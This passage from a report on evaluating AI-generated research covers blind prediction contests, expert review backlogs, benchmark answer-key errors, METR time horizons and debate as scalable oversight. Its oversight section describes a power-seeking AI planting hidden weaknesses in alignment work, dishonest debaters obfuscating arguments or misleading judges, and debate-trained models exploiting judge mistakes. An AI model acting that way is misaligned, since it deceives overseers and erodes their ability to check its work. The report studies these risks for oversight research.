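1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

which raises 196 to about 550. If both sides work on the same targets, much of this extra uncertainty cancels out.

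Giving both sides the same questions helps even more when the task is to predict results. Suppose a system is right 70 per cent of the time and an expert 60 per cent. To detect that difference with separate questions, the organiser would need about 353 per side, or 706 altogether. With shared questions, only those that one side gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. If the system alone is right on 20 per cent and the expert alone on 10 per cent, about 235 questions are enough.

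### What can spoil the comparison

A company might announce ten successful molecules from its AI, and a university laboratory four from its chemists. If the company tested 200 molecules and the laboratory 20, the AI's hit rate was 5 per cent and the chemists' was 20 per cent. Readers need the number of attempts, including failures, to know which side did better. Companies often have commercial reasons to withhold such information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence about how far AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

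Results also depend on who chooses the candidates to test. Si and colleagues tested this in their first study by including a third set of ideas, which the AI had generated but one of the researchers had selected. These scored 5.34 overall, compared with 4.85 for the ideas the AI had ranked highest, and 32 of the 49 ideas differed between the two sets. If a scientist picks the most promising of an AI's suggestions before any experiment, the hit rate therefore measures the scientist's judgement as well as the AI's. A person who rewrites the question, notices a dead end or repairs the code also contributes to the result. A fair report would record each of these interventions.

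Leaked answers can make a system look inventive when it is only reproducing them. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, for example, newer models' training data already covered the method they were supposed to match. Organisers can test a model on results published after its training data ends, but they also have to block internet access and check for earlier talks or drafts that revealed the results.

Experts often get much less time than they would normally take. In the first Stanford study, they spent an average of 5.5 hours on their ideas, and 37 of the 49 thought of one on the spot. On average, they ranked it in about the top 43% of all their past ideas. The AI generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, only about 200 of them distinct, and submitted the best. The study therefore compared the AI's best ideas with fairly typical ones from the experts.

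It is not obvious what equal resources would mean when comparing a system with experts. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) uses the same evaluation to compare methods from researchers and AI agents for correcting known faults in AI models. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher $150, so a researcher's eight-hour day cost as much as about 300 hours of agent time. Someone deciding how to spend a research budget should compare the two at equal cost, but equal numbers of attempts might be a better basis for finding out which has better judgement.

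A comparison can avoid all these faults and still test the wrong task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong gave them and four other models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### CASP's blind predictions

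Since 1994, biologists have run a comparison that avoids most of these problems, called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and for decades scientists tried to predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids. *Introduction to Protein Structure Prediction* (2017) recounts that people had claimed several times to have solved the problem. CASP began as a way to test such claims.

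It takes place every two years and works as follows:

1. Laboratories that are about to determine a protein's structure by experiment give the organisers its sequence.
2. The organisers publish the sequence, and groups around the world submit predictions by a deadline.
3. The laboratories finish their experiments.
4. Independent assessors compare every prediction with the measured structure.

The main score, GDT, compares the positions of the amino acids in the two structures:

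GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured position, P₂ is the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A prediction with percentages of 70, 85, 95 and 100 would score 87.5. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 and finished far ahead of about a hundred other groups. Specialists accepted the result quickly. They did not need to understand how the program worked, and DeepMind could not have chosen easy proteins, seen the answers or hidden its failures.

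CASP is affordable because the laboratories were going to determine the structures anyway. Many other fields also have experiments under way whose results nobody knows yet. For example, an organiser could ask an AI system and a panel of doctors to predict the results of 235 clinical trials already in progress. The organiser might wait three years for the results but would not have to pay for the trials. In mathematics, First Proof uses a similar safeguard by asking research questions whose authors have kept their solutions private.

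Blind prediction tests do not control how much people help the software. *Assessment of protein assembly prediction in CASP13* (2019) notes that predictions of how several proteins fit together still relied on "sizeable human intervention". Scores in that category therefore ranked the combined work of people and software. CAMEO, a companion project to CASP, reduces the problem by testing prediction programs automatically. As *Protein Structure Tokenization* (2025) explains, CAMEO uses sequences that the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures, releases each week shortly before the structures.

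The protein's shape also exists whether or not anyone predicts it. New protein or drug designs have to be made and tested, so the organiser has to pay for the experiments. CASP's other safeguards still apply. Both sides could receive the same targets and budget, and submit a fixed number of designs before any testing. A laboratory could then mix the designs under coded labels, test them all together and publish every result.

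### Rediscovering relativity and redesigning racing cars

The proposed Einstein Test would avoid waiting for experiments by using discoveries that scientists have already confirmed. A committee would give an AI system everything known before a great breakthrough, such as special relativity in 1905, and nothing that came later. The system could ask for the result of any experiment that was feasible at the time. It would pass if it reached a theory equivalent to the historical one or better, and fail if it gave up or confidently gave a wrong answer.

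The rule about wrong answers is good because it prevents a system from passing by making hundreds of guesses. Passing even a few such tests would also be impressive, since almost no physicist of 1905 would have done so. But removing later knowledge is difficult, and a model trained only on text from before 1905 would have far less to learn from than today's models. The committee could also give too much away in its question. Part of Einstein's achievement was to see that the trouble lay in ordinary ideas about time, and asking the system to explain why moving clocks run slow would reveal that insight.

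A test made only of breakthroughs would also favour systems that make bold proposals. A system that always proposed a new theory would do well on Mercury's orbit but badly on Uranus's, which an unseen planet explained. A fair test should therefore include both kinds of problem. There are also too few great breakthroughs to estimate a success rate precisely.

Comparing an AI's ideas with what people did is easier for ordinary research. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) gave AI agents the earlier literature and checked their ideas against the papers people later wrote. Even the closest idea for each paper fully matched only 42 per cent of the checklist items about the research problem and 12 per cent of those about the method. These figures show that the agents would have done different research, but they do not measure whether it would have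 been worse.

*Adversarial Fast-Moving Real-World Domains as Test Beds For Benchmarking AI Scientist Capabilities* reduces the risk of leaked answers by using competitions in which experts keep producing new designs. In one test, before the 2026 season, models suggested features for Formula 1 cars, and the researchers compared these with what the teams built. GPT-5.2 did best, matching 10 of 40 real innovations with 166 ideas. In the other, models built 108 decks for the card game Magic: The Gathering soon after new cards came out. The best deck contained five of the seven new cards used in the deck that placed third at a professional tournament.

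These tests use fresh answers and report the number of attempts. But they still score a system on how closely it matches the experts, so they cannot show that it is better than them. A brilliant feature that no Formula 1 team had thought of would count as a miss. For Magic, a simple remedy is to have strong players play the AI's decks against the professionals' decks and count the wins, but a similar test for Formula 1 would require someone to build the car.

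## Does expert evaluation keep pace as systems improve?

Expert evaluation probably cannot keep pace if experts have to read everything AI systems produce. A company can double its output of proofs or hypotheses by buying more computing time, but training a specialist takes years. Experts cope better when a computer checks part of the work, or when judging a sample is enough. Each result may also become harder to judge as systems improve, as people often assume, but there is little evidence on this because hardly anyone records how long judging takes.

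### Four pressures on the experts

As problems get harder, fewer people are qualified to judge the answers. Thousands of people can mark a university algebra exam, but checking OpenAI's claim about Connes's conjecture required someone who knew von Neumann algebras and could read Lean. Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody pays these experts to check other people's claims, and that doing so takes time away from proving their own theorems.

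Each answer may also take longer to judge, because proofs get longer and use less familiar methods. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) argues that correctness is what referees are least able to guarantee for long proofs, although many people think of it as the main thing a referee guarantees.

Experts tend to disagree more near the limit of what is known, so a reliable verdict requires more of them. If each referee is right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three will be right 97 per cent of the time. If each is right only 70 per cent of the time, it takes 15 to reach about 95 per cent. Real referees often make the same mistakes, so even 15 might not be enough.

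Finally, AI makes it easier to produce work that needs judging. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that the effort of writing a paper used to act as a rough filter, which AI has weakened. Nee and colleagues found that the number of authors who submitted at least ten mathematics papers between January and August rose by 170 per cent from 2025 to 2026, though they still made up only 0.49 per cent of the total.

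### A model of the backlog

Kallel and El Louadi express the problem as two rates. Let B be the weekly budget for generating claims, g the cost of generating one, H the hours that experts can give each week, and a the hours they need to judge one claim. Then

claims produced per week = B / g

claims judged per week = H / a

Suppose that 50 specialists each work 4 hours a week judging claims, and that each claim takes 20 hours. Together they can judge 10 claims a week. A company that spends $1 million a week generating claims at $2,000 apiece, close to the cost OpenAI reported for each of its ten August results, would produce 500 a week. Judging them all would take 2,500 specialists.

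The table adds the four pressures one at a time, with each row keeping the changes above it.

| Change | Claims produced per week | Claims judged per week |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 500 | 10 |
| Each claim takes 40 hours to judge | 500 | 5 |
| Only 25 of the specialists are qualified | 500 | 2.5 |
| Each claim needs two judges | 500 | 1.25 |
| Generating a claim costs $1,000 | 1,000 | 1.25 |

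The share of claims that the specialists judge falls from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how moderate changes multiply into a large drop.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats every claim as equally worth an expert's time. In practice people can use triage, which means rejecting the least promising claims quickly and saving the experts for the rest. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give a formula for its value. Let p be the share of claims that are valid, r the share of invalid claims that a filter rejects, and m the share of valid claims that it rejects by mistake. For each valid claim they find, the experts have to read an average of

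1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / [p(1 − m)]

claims. If 5 per cent of claims are valid and there is no filter, that comes to 20. On a set of research-level mathematics problems, an AI filter that Nie and colleagues built rejected 58 per cent of the invalid solutions while losing no more than 5 per cent of the valid ones. At those rates the experts would read about 9.4 claims for each valid one. The 50 specialists would still judge only 10 claims a week, but they would find about one valid claim every week instead of one every two weeks.

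Nie and colleagues set the strictness of their filter using solutions they already knew to be right or wrong. This would be harder for problems that no expert can solve. A filter might also reject a valid solution because it was unusual.

Sampling helps to estimate how reliable a system is. If specialists judge 100 claims chosen at random and find 60 correct, the share of correct claims overall is probably between about 50 and 70 per cent, whether the system has produced 5,000 claims or 5 million. The 50 specialists could judge this sample in ten weeks. However, a sample cannot show which of the remaining claims are correct, and a mathematician who wants to use a particular theorem needs to know whether that theorem is correct.

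Experts could also become more numerous or work faster. Kallel and El Louadi assume that the supply of experts is fixed for the next few years, but accept that more mathematicians are learning to read formal proofs. Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper that lists its claims, evidence and assumptions and shows how they depend on one another. The author would do this work once, which would save every reader from having to reconstruct the argument from prose.

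Another response is to accept fewer papers. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section began requiring peer review of survey articles before listing them, because AI had made them so easy to write.

### First Proof

First Proof, a project run by four mathematicians, gives some of the best evidence of how much work expert judgement takes. In February 2026 it published ten research problems whose solutions were still private and let anyone try to solve them with AI. There was no formal grading. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet.

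In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran a stricter test than their first. They chose ten new problems whose contributors had unpublished proofs of at most eight pages, and ran four AI systems on them for up to 24 hours with no human help. The systems produced 39 solutions, one fewer than planned because of a technical fault. Thirty referees met at Harvard for two days, and two or three judged each solution without knowing which system had written it. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, meaning one that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

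If thirty people worked for the full two days of the meeting, they spent 60 person-days, or about a day and a half per solution. With eight-hour days, that is about 12 hours per solution, or four to six hours for each referee's report. This estimate excludes the work of choosing the problems, checking the human proofs and making the final decisions. Judging a solution to an open problem might take longer, because the problems at this meeting already had known answers and referees could compare several attempts at the same one.

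ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one of the four systems, cost $117 for all ten problems, or about $12 each. If a referee's time is worth $100 an hour, judging each solution cost about $1,200, a hundred times as much as producing it with ChatGPT. The most expensive system, built at the University of California, Los Angeles, cost about $480 a problem, less than half the cost of judging.

Some wrong solutions were easy to reject. One contained two false inequalities on its first page, and another cited a nonexistent theorem that matched the one it was supposed to prove. Errors in other solutions were harder to spot. In a problem about a random process, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro used a result that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere, an error that a non-expert would struggle to find. For another problem, referees spent a long time on a step that a system had described as already known. The step was not in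 the literature, although the referees thought it was probably true.

Correct solutions could also be slow to judge. Moskowitz reports that some were so strange or clumsy that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. The systems often gave too much detail on routine steps and too little on difficult ones. So some of that time was due to bad writing, which could improve even as the problems get harder.

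The referees seem to have disagreed only a little. The differences the editors describe were between neighbouring grades, such as major revisions and rejection. By contrast, the reviewers in Si and colleagues' study of research ideas agreed only slightly more often than chance. A referee who rejects a proof can usually point to the step that fails, so disagreement may be a smaller problem in mathematics than in experimental science.

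First Proof (2026) held a third round in October, again with ten problems, 30 experts and a two-day meeting. The human proofs could now be up to 12 pages long, and five AI systems took part. The best, an academic system called ProofCouncil, solved nine problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had solved five in the second round. The cost of running OpenAI's model fell from $117 to $36 between the two rounds. Jiang and colleagues warn against combining the rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

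In this round, wrong answers could receive negative marks, so systems had a reason to withhold uncertain answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that one system, Siege, declined to answer five problems. Experts have less to read when systems withhold wrong answers.

Because five of Siege's answers were missing, the experts had at most 45 solutions to judge, so they had at least 1.3 person-days for each. This is close to the figure for June, so better systems and longer proofs did not obviously require more expert time. But both meetings lasted two days, and the experts may have fitted their work to the time available.

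### A release of 372 results

First Proof controls how many solutions its referees receive, but a company can release as many as it likes. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 372 results on open mathematical problems. It claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000.

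Forty-two per cent of the results came with complete Lean proofs, and about 216 did not. Judging those 216 at First Proof's 12 hours per solution would take roughly 2,600 hours, the equivalent of five or six meetings of 30 experts. The results with Lean proofs need much less work, but someone still has to check that their formal statements match the original problems. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that they did.

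By then OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. That count is a minimum, since nobody could have read everything carefully in four days. Leech and colleagues regard repairs as normal in advanced mathematics.

### Marking a replication

Judging experimental work can take longer still. *PaperBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 AI research papers by writing code that reproduces their results, without looking at the original code. A rubric breaks each replication down into small requirements, 8,316 in total across the 20 papers, and the final score is the weighted share of requirements the agent meets.

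The rubrics make marking more consistent, but it is still slow. An expert needed tens of hours to mark one attempt, and writing each rubric with one of the paper's authors took weeks. At 30 hours per attempt, marking one attempt at each of the 20 papers would take 600 hours, more than First Proof's 30 referees spent in total at Harvard. The PaperBench team therefore used a language model for most of the marking.

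### When the answer key is wrong

Many tests avoid repeated marking by asking questions with short answers that a computer can check against an answer key. Experts then only have to be right once, when they write the key, but even this is difficult on very hard questions.

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions that are meant to be at the limit of expert knowledge. Its reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if this would take more than five minutes. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, examined the chemistry and biology questions and estimated that 29 per cent of the answers conflicted with published research. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element that may not be a gas and of which scientists have made only a handful of atoms.

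The exam's creators then commissioned their own review of the biology, chemistry and health questions, and put the error rate at about 18 per cent. If that is right, a perfect system would score about 82 per cent on those questions. A system that scored 90 per cent would have to reproduce some of the mistakes.

More careful vetting has not eliminated errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the questions in Epoch AI's FrontierMath test, and a typical question takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours. Yet *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the questions.

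Epoch AI's newer collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, contains questions that nobody has answered, so it has no answer key that could contain errors. Each problem has its own verifier, a program that tests proposed solutions. For example, one problem asks for graphs with a certain property, and its verifier can check whether a proposed graph has it. On 31 July 2026 Epoch AI withdrew two problems because their verifiers might not accept correct solutions. One asked for a surface with many singularities (points where it is not smooth), and the other for a method of deciding whether a knot can be undone by letting the string pass through itself once.

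Adamczewski (2026), who himself works at Epoch AI, writes in *OEIS Open* that such verifiers are laborious to write and prone to error. A verifier can confirm that a proposed object works but cannot show that no such object exists, and Epoch AI estimates that between 10 and 40 per cent of the problems have no solution of the kind they ask for. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a solution counts towards the headline results only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

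### Tests that Lean can mark

Lean can replace these separate verifiers when people can state a problem formally. Adamczewski tested AI models on 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, asking them to prove each conjecture or its negation in Lean. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them with a limit of $50 per attempt, and the successes cost $10 each on average. Lean checked the proofs, so Adamczewski did not need experts to mark them.

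Adamczewski then ran a second checking program on the same model's work. It accepted two proofs that had exceeded the first program's computing limits, but did not confirm the solutions to five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect. The total fell to 144. He did not recheck the other statements himself, so some of them may also fail to express the intended conjecture.

These conjectures had probably received little attention before. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, provides a harder test, using 68 problems that Bloom picked from 652 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent of them with a budget of $300 per problem.

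In tests like these, experts spend their time choosing and stating the problems. That work does not grow with the number of systems tested or the length of their proofs, so marking need not take much more effort as systems improve. But the experts have to keep finding new problems as old ones are solved. Epoch AI reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026.

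### METR's time horizons

METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each AI system's results:

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β describes how quickly the system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The system's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

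A computer can mark most of the tasks, so much of the human effort goes into the baselines, the records of how long people take. For its original study in 2025, METR collected more than 800 baselines, which took 2,529 hours. Baselines for longer tasks take far more time. If three people each did 50 tasks lasting 40 hours apiece, the baselines would take 6,000 hours. Each time systems double the length of task they can handle, the human time needed for a baseline at that length doubles too.

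If a system succeeds at nearly every task in the set, METR has little evidence of where it would start to fail, and the estimate becomes vague:

| Model | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1 to 4.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 14.5 hours | 6 to 98 hours |

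The top of the interval is about 4.5 times the bottom for GPT-5 and 16 times the bottom for Opus 4.6, even though METR had added more long tasks before making the Opus 4.6 estimate. METR warned that the Opus 4.6 result was extremely noisy because few of the tasks in its set were still hard for the model.

### Evidence from inside the companies

When public tests no longer distinguish between systems, evaluators can look at how AI performs in a company's own work. For example, in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

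Internal data can cover work that is too long or expensive to turn into a test. But METR depended on Anthropic for access, and the company's redactions prevent outsiders from repeating the analysis. The estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, which tend to be the easiest to check, so progress on open-ended research could be slower.

Anthropic has also used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. A model can rate thousands of pieces of work cheaply, but it may share blind spots with the model that did the work. A constant bias would distort the 26 per cent figure more than the direction of the change, and rating error is unlikely to explain all of such a large rise. However, the ratings cover who led the work, not how good the research was.

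Planned Obsolescence compares science to a court, which excludes some informative evidence, such as rumours, so that people who start with different opinions can accept the verdict. Redacted data and a company's ratings of its own work may be the best available evidence about the newest systems, but they are unlikely to persuade someone who distrusts the company.

### Has anyone measured how the cost grows?

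No study appears to directly measure how the cost of expert evaluation changes as AI systems improve. People infer that it rises. Kallel and El Louadi measured the size of OpenAI's formal statements and counted the definitions, but they did not time anyone reading them. PaperBench's figure comes from one set of papers at one time. METR's baselines cost more as tasks get longer, but that is the cost of measuring human performance, and it is little evidence of how long it takes to judge an AI's work.

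Measuring the change directly would require experts to judge older and newer models' answers to the same problems, without knowing which was which, and record their hours. The time could rise or fall, since a better model may make subtler mistakes but may also produce fewer hopeless answers and explain the good ones more clearly. First Proof's experts found that the leading models cited earlier work much better in October than before, which should save referees some searching, but most of the writing was still poor.

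## Can AI assistance let people judge work beyond their own ability?

AI systems could help people judge work that is too long or difficult to judge alone. Researchers call methods for doing this scalable oversight, and most of these methods assume that evaluating an answer is easier than producing it. If so, an AI assistant no stronger than the system it checks could still help a person find that system's mistakes. Researchers disagree about how often the assumption holds. In experiments, AI help has improved judgement under some conditions but not others.

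### Is evaluation easier than generation?

Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that judging work is usually easier than doing it. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, he points out that football fans can tell who is winning, and that shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. He also cites NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper for it takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12, yet two committees judging the same papers made the same decision 77 per cent of the time. But NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would still agree 62.5 per cent of the time.

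Computer science has a formal version of the idea. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. For example, a completed sudoku is easy to check even if the grid is enormous, but filling in an enormous grid can take impossibly long. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve. But NP only includes problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the analogy can't show that the answer to a new question, such as whether a plan is safe, is easy to check.

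Paul Christiano, who proposed some of the first oversight methods, is also optimistic about evaluation. John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) attributes to him the view that checking solutions is generally easy, and explains why Wentworth believes the opposite. Wentworth thinks that if he researched almost any object in his house, such as his keyboard or fridge, he would find flaws he had never noticed but would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. Wentworth expects safety research delegated to AI to go wrong in the same way, because people won't know what to look for.

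The comments on Wentworth's post connect this to NP. To apply the formal idea to fridges, a buyer would need to write a test that a fridge passes only if it is the best one for them in the long run, and nobody knows how to do that.

Defenders of the optimistic view reply that they are claiming only that judging work is easier than doing it. A shopper may miss many of a fridge's flaws and still be much better at choosing a fridge than at building one. This reply is reasonable for fridges because people can live with a mediocre one. It is less reassuring when a single missed flaw could be disastrous. People then need to find the flaws that matter, and it doesn't help much that doing the work themselves would have been even harder.

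Leike accepts that there are exceptions. Buyers can't judge nutritional supplements without laboratory equipment, and many are of poor quality. Evaluation is also harder when the author may be trying to deceive the evaluator. A reviewer can't safely run a program that might be malicious, and Leike suggests that rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

### Judging safety research written by AI

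This dispute matters for AI safety because some developers plan to have AI systems do much of the research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Leike's plan was for AI to produce most of this research while people concentrated on evaluating it. He says this research would need especially close scrutiny because it would influence how developers build the next generation of systems, and a system seeking power could exploit that influence. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden weakness in a model. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss the weakness.

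Some of this research is easier to judge than the rest. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes research that experiments can test from conceptual research, which people can assess only by judging the arguments. If an AI invents a lie detector for language models, researchers can train some models to lie about known facts and count how many lies the detector catches. But suppose an AI argues that a system that behaves well while people can switch it off will continue to behave well when they can't. Nobody can safely test this claim by experiment, so people have to decide whether the argument is convincing.

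Carlsmith is more optimistic about automating the first kind. The two kinds overlap somewhat, because someone still has to argue that a lie detector tested on today's models will work on more capable ones. The second kind is already hard for people to evaluate when other people write it. Leike acknowledges that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any particular conceptual work is real progress. Even so, Wentworth thinks there is a significant chance that people will successfully hand most alignment work to AI, though he doesn't expect it.

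### How debate works

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI system decides who is right. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument, because the systems can narrow their disagreement to a single step. Suppose they disagree about the sum of a million numbers:

1. The first system claims that the sum is S, and the second denies it.
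2. The first system gives a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge confirms that the two subtotals add up to S.
3. If S is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too. The second system chooses one to challenge.
4. They repeat the process with that half of the list. After about 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge looks it up.

If S is correct, the first system can defend it by giving correct subtotals at every step. If S is wrong, the second system can always pick a wrong subtotal, until the first system is defending a number that isn't in the list. The judge does about 20 additions instead of a million.

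Debate can also settle questions whose answers have no short proof. Take the question of whether White can force a win in a board game. This means that White has a first move x₁ such that, for every reply y₁, White has a second move x₂, and so on:

∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ … W(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …)

The symbol ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", and W means that White has won after those moves. If a game lasts 30 moves with ten options at each move, there are 10³⁰ possible games, far too many to check. In a debate, one system chooses White's moves and the other chooses Black's, and the judge only has to look at the final position. If both play perfectly, the system playing White wins exactly when White can force a win.

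Irving and colleagues used this idea to prove that debate, with perfect play on both sides, lets a polynomial-time judge answer any question in PSPACE, a result summarised in *The Oversight Game* (2025). A polynomial-time judge takes a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in NP and probably much more.

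Real debaters will not play perfectly. A dishonest one might break a false claim into so many complicated steps that its honest opponent can't tell which one to challenge, even though it knows something is wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) says a newer method, prover–estimator debate, has made progress on it. In this method, the second system estimates how likely each step is to be true, so it doesn't have to identify the false one.

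Human judges also have weaknesses that the theorem leaves out. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that a system can mislead people by how it presents true statements. This is a risk for any judge who has to weigh evidence, though not for one who only looks up a number.

Finally, the judge must be able to settle the last disputed step. Suppose the million numbers are counts of surviving cells in a million laboratory wells. The debate can narrow the dispute to a single well, but then someone has to count the cells in it. If the systems disagree about a drug that nobody has tried, someone has to try it. As with PAC verification, the judge needs some data that does not come from the systems. Debate can still save a lot of work by identifying which measurement would settle the dispute.

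### Experiments with debate

Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, said that nobody really knew how well such oversight methods worked and that researchers should build prototypes to find out. In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues published one of the largest recent tests with human judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which included five experiments with 507 people. Each question had two possible answers and was about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft or "mirror life". People chose an answer, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In a comparison experiment, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which might be right or wrong. Other experiments used AI judges.

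| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41% | 58% |
| One person, single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| One person, debate, then a question on a related topic | 51% | 58% |
| Several people, debate and a weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

The improvements for individual people and for weighted votes were statistically significant, as was the smaller one for GPT-5.2. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related topics, but chance could easily explain the difference on those topics.

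Debate corrected false beliefs without making people reliable judges. The experiment was designed so that about half the participants would start with a false belief about the topic, which helps explain why the group initially did worse than guessing. After the debate, participants chose the right answer 58 per cent of the time, which isn't clearly better than guessing when each experiment had only about 100 people.

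AI judges may need a critic more capable than they are. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model answer programming and logic problems. The same model then acted as a critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Without a critic, the judge heard only from the model that had written the answer. Adding the critic improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points out of 100 for three of five pairs of models, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers, but made no difference for the other two.

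In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judges did much less of their own checking once they had a critic. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than the debate that followed. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and a computer could mark all the answers, which isn't true of most research.

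The gap in ability between judge and system also matters. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared debate with three other oversight games. For a given gap, debate worked best, but all four games worked less well as the system under oversight became stronger.

Developers could also use debate to train AI systems by rewarding the winner. Carro and colleagues mention two studies from 2026. In one, models trained through debate were less likely to game their scores than models trained with a standard method that uses AI feedback. In the other, debate training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the models also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

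### How many errors do AI reviewers find?

An AI system can also review a paper by itself and give people a list of possible errors. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, tested this on 83 published papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1 per cent of them. Only 6.1 per cent of the errors it reported were among those acknowledged, so a reader would have had to check about 15 false alarms for each real error. The true share of real errors may be slightly higher, because Son and colleagues counted any error that had not been acknowledged as a false alarm.

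The 21 per cent figure is out of date, although *The Verification Bottleneck* still quoted it in 2026 as what current AI can do. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested AI on 26 of the same papers, which contained 29 errors in equations and proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors in a single reading, and the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) found 26. PAT divides a paper into sections, spends more computing time on the harder ones, has AI agents check each section, and combines their reports.

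Some of the improvement since 2025 comes from the test itself, which left out errors in images and used more lenient marking. It also counted only the known errors each system found, not false alarms.

Google offered PAT to people submitting papers to the computer science conferences STOC and ICML, and the tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. Among authors who answered a survey, 12 per cent at STOC and 35 per cent at ICML said PAT had found a theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. But only 56 per cent at STOC and 65 per cent at ICML said its comments were mostly or entirely factual. Authors can quickly dismiss a mistaken comment because they know their own papers well, but a referee seeing the paper for the first time would need longer.

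### OSVerify

Nie and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by separating the search for errors from the decision about whether they are real. This applies Leike's principle to reviewing itself, since checking a suspected error should be easier than finding one. Their program, OSVerify, is the AI filter mentioned in the previous section. It works in two stages:

1. A proposer reads the whole proof, then divides it into smaller and smaller parts and looks for possible errors in each.
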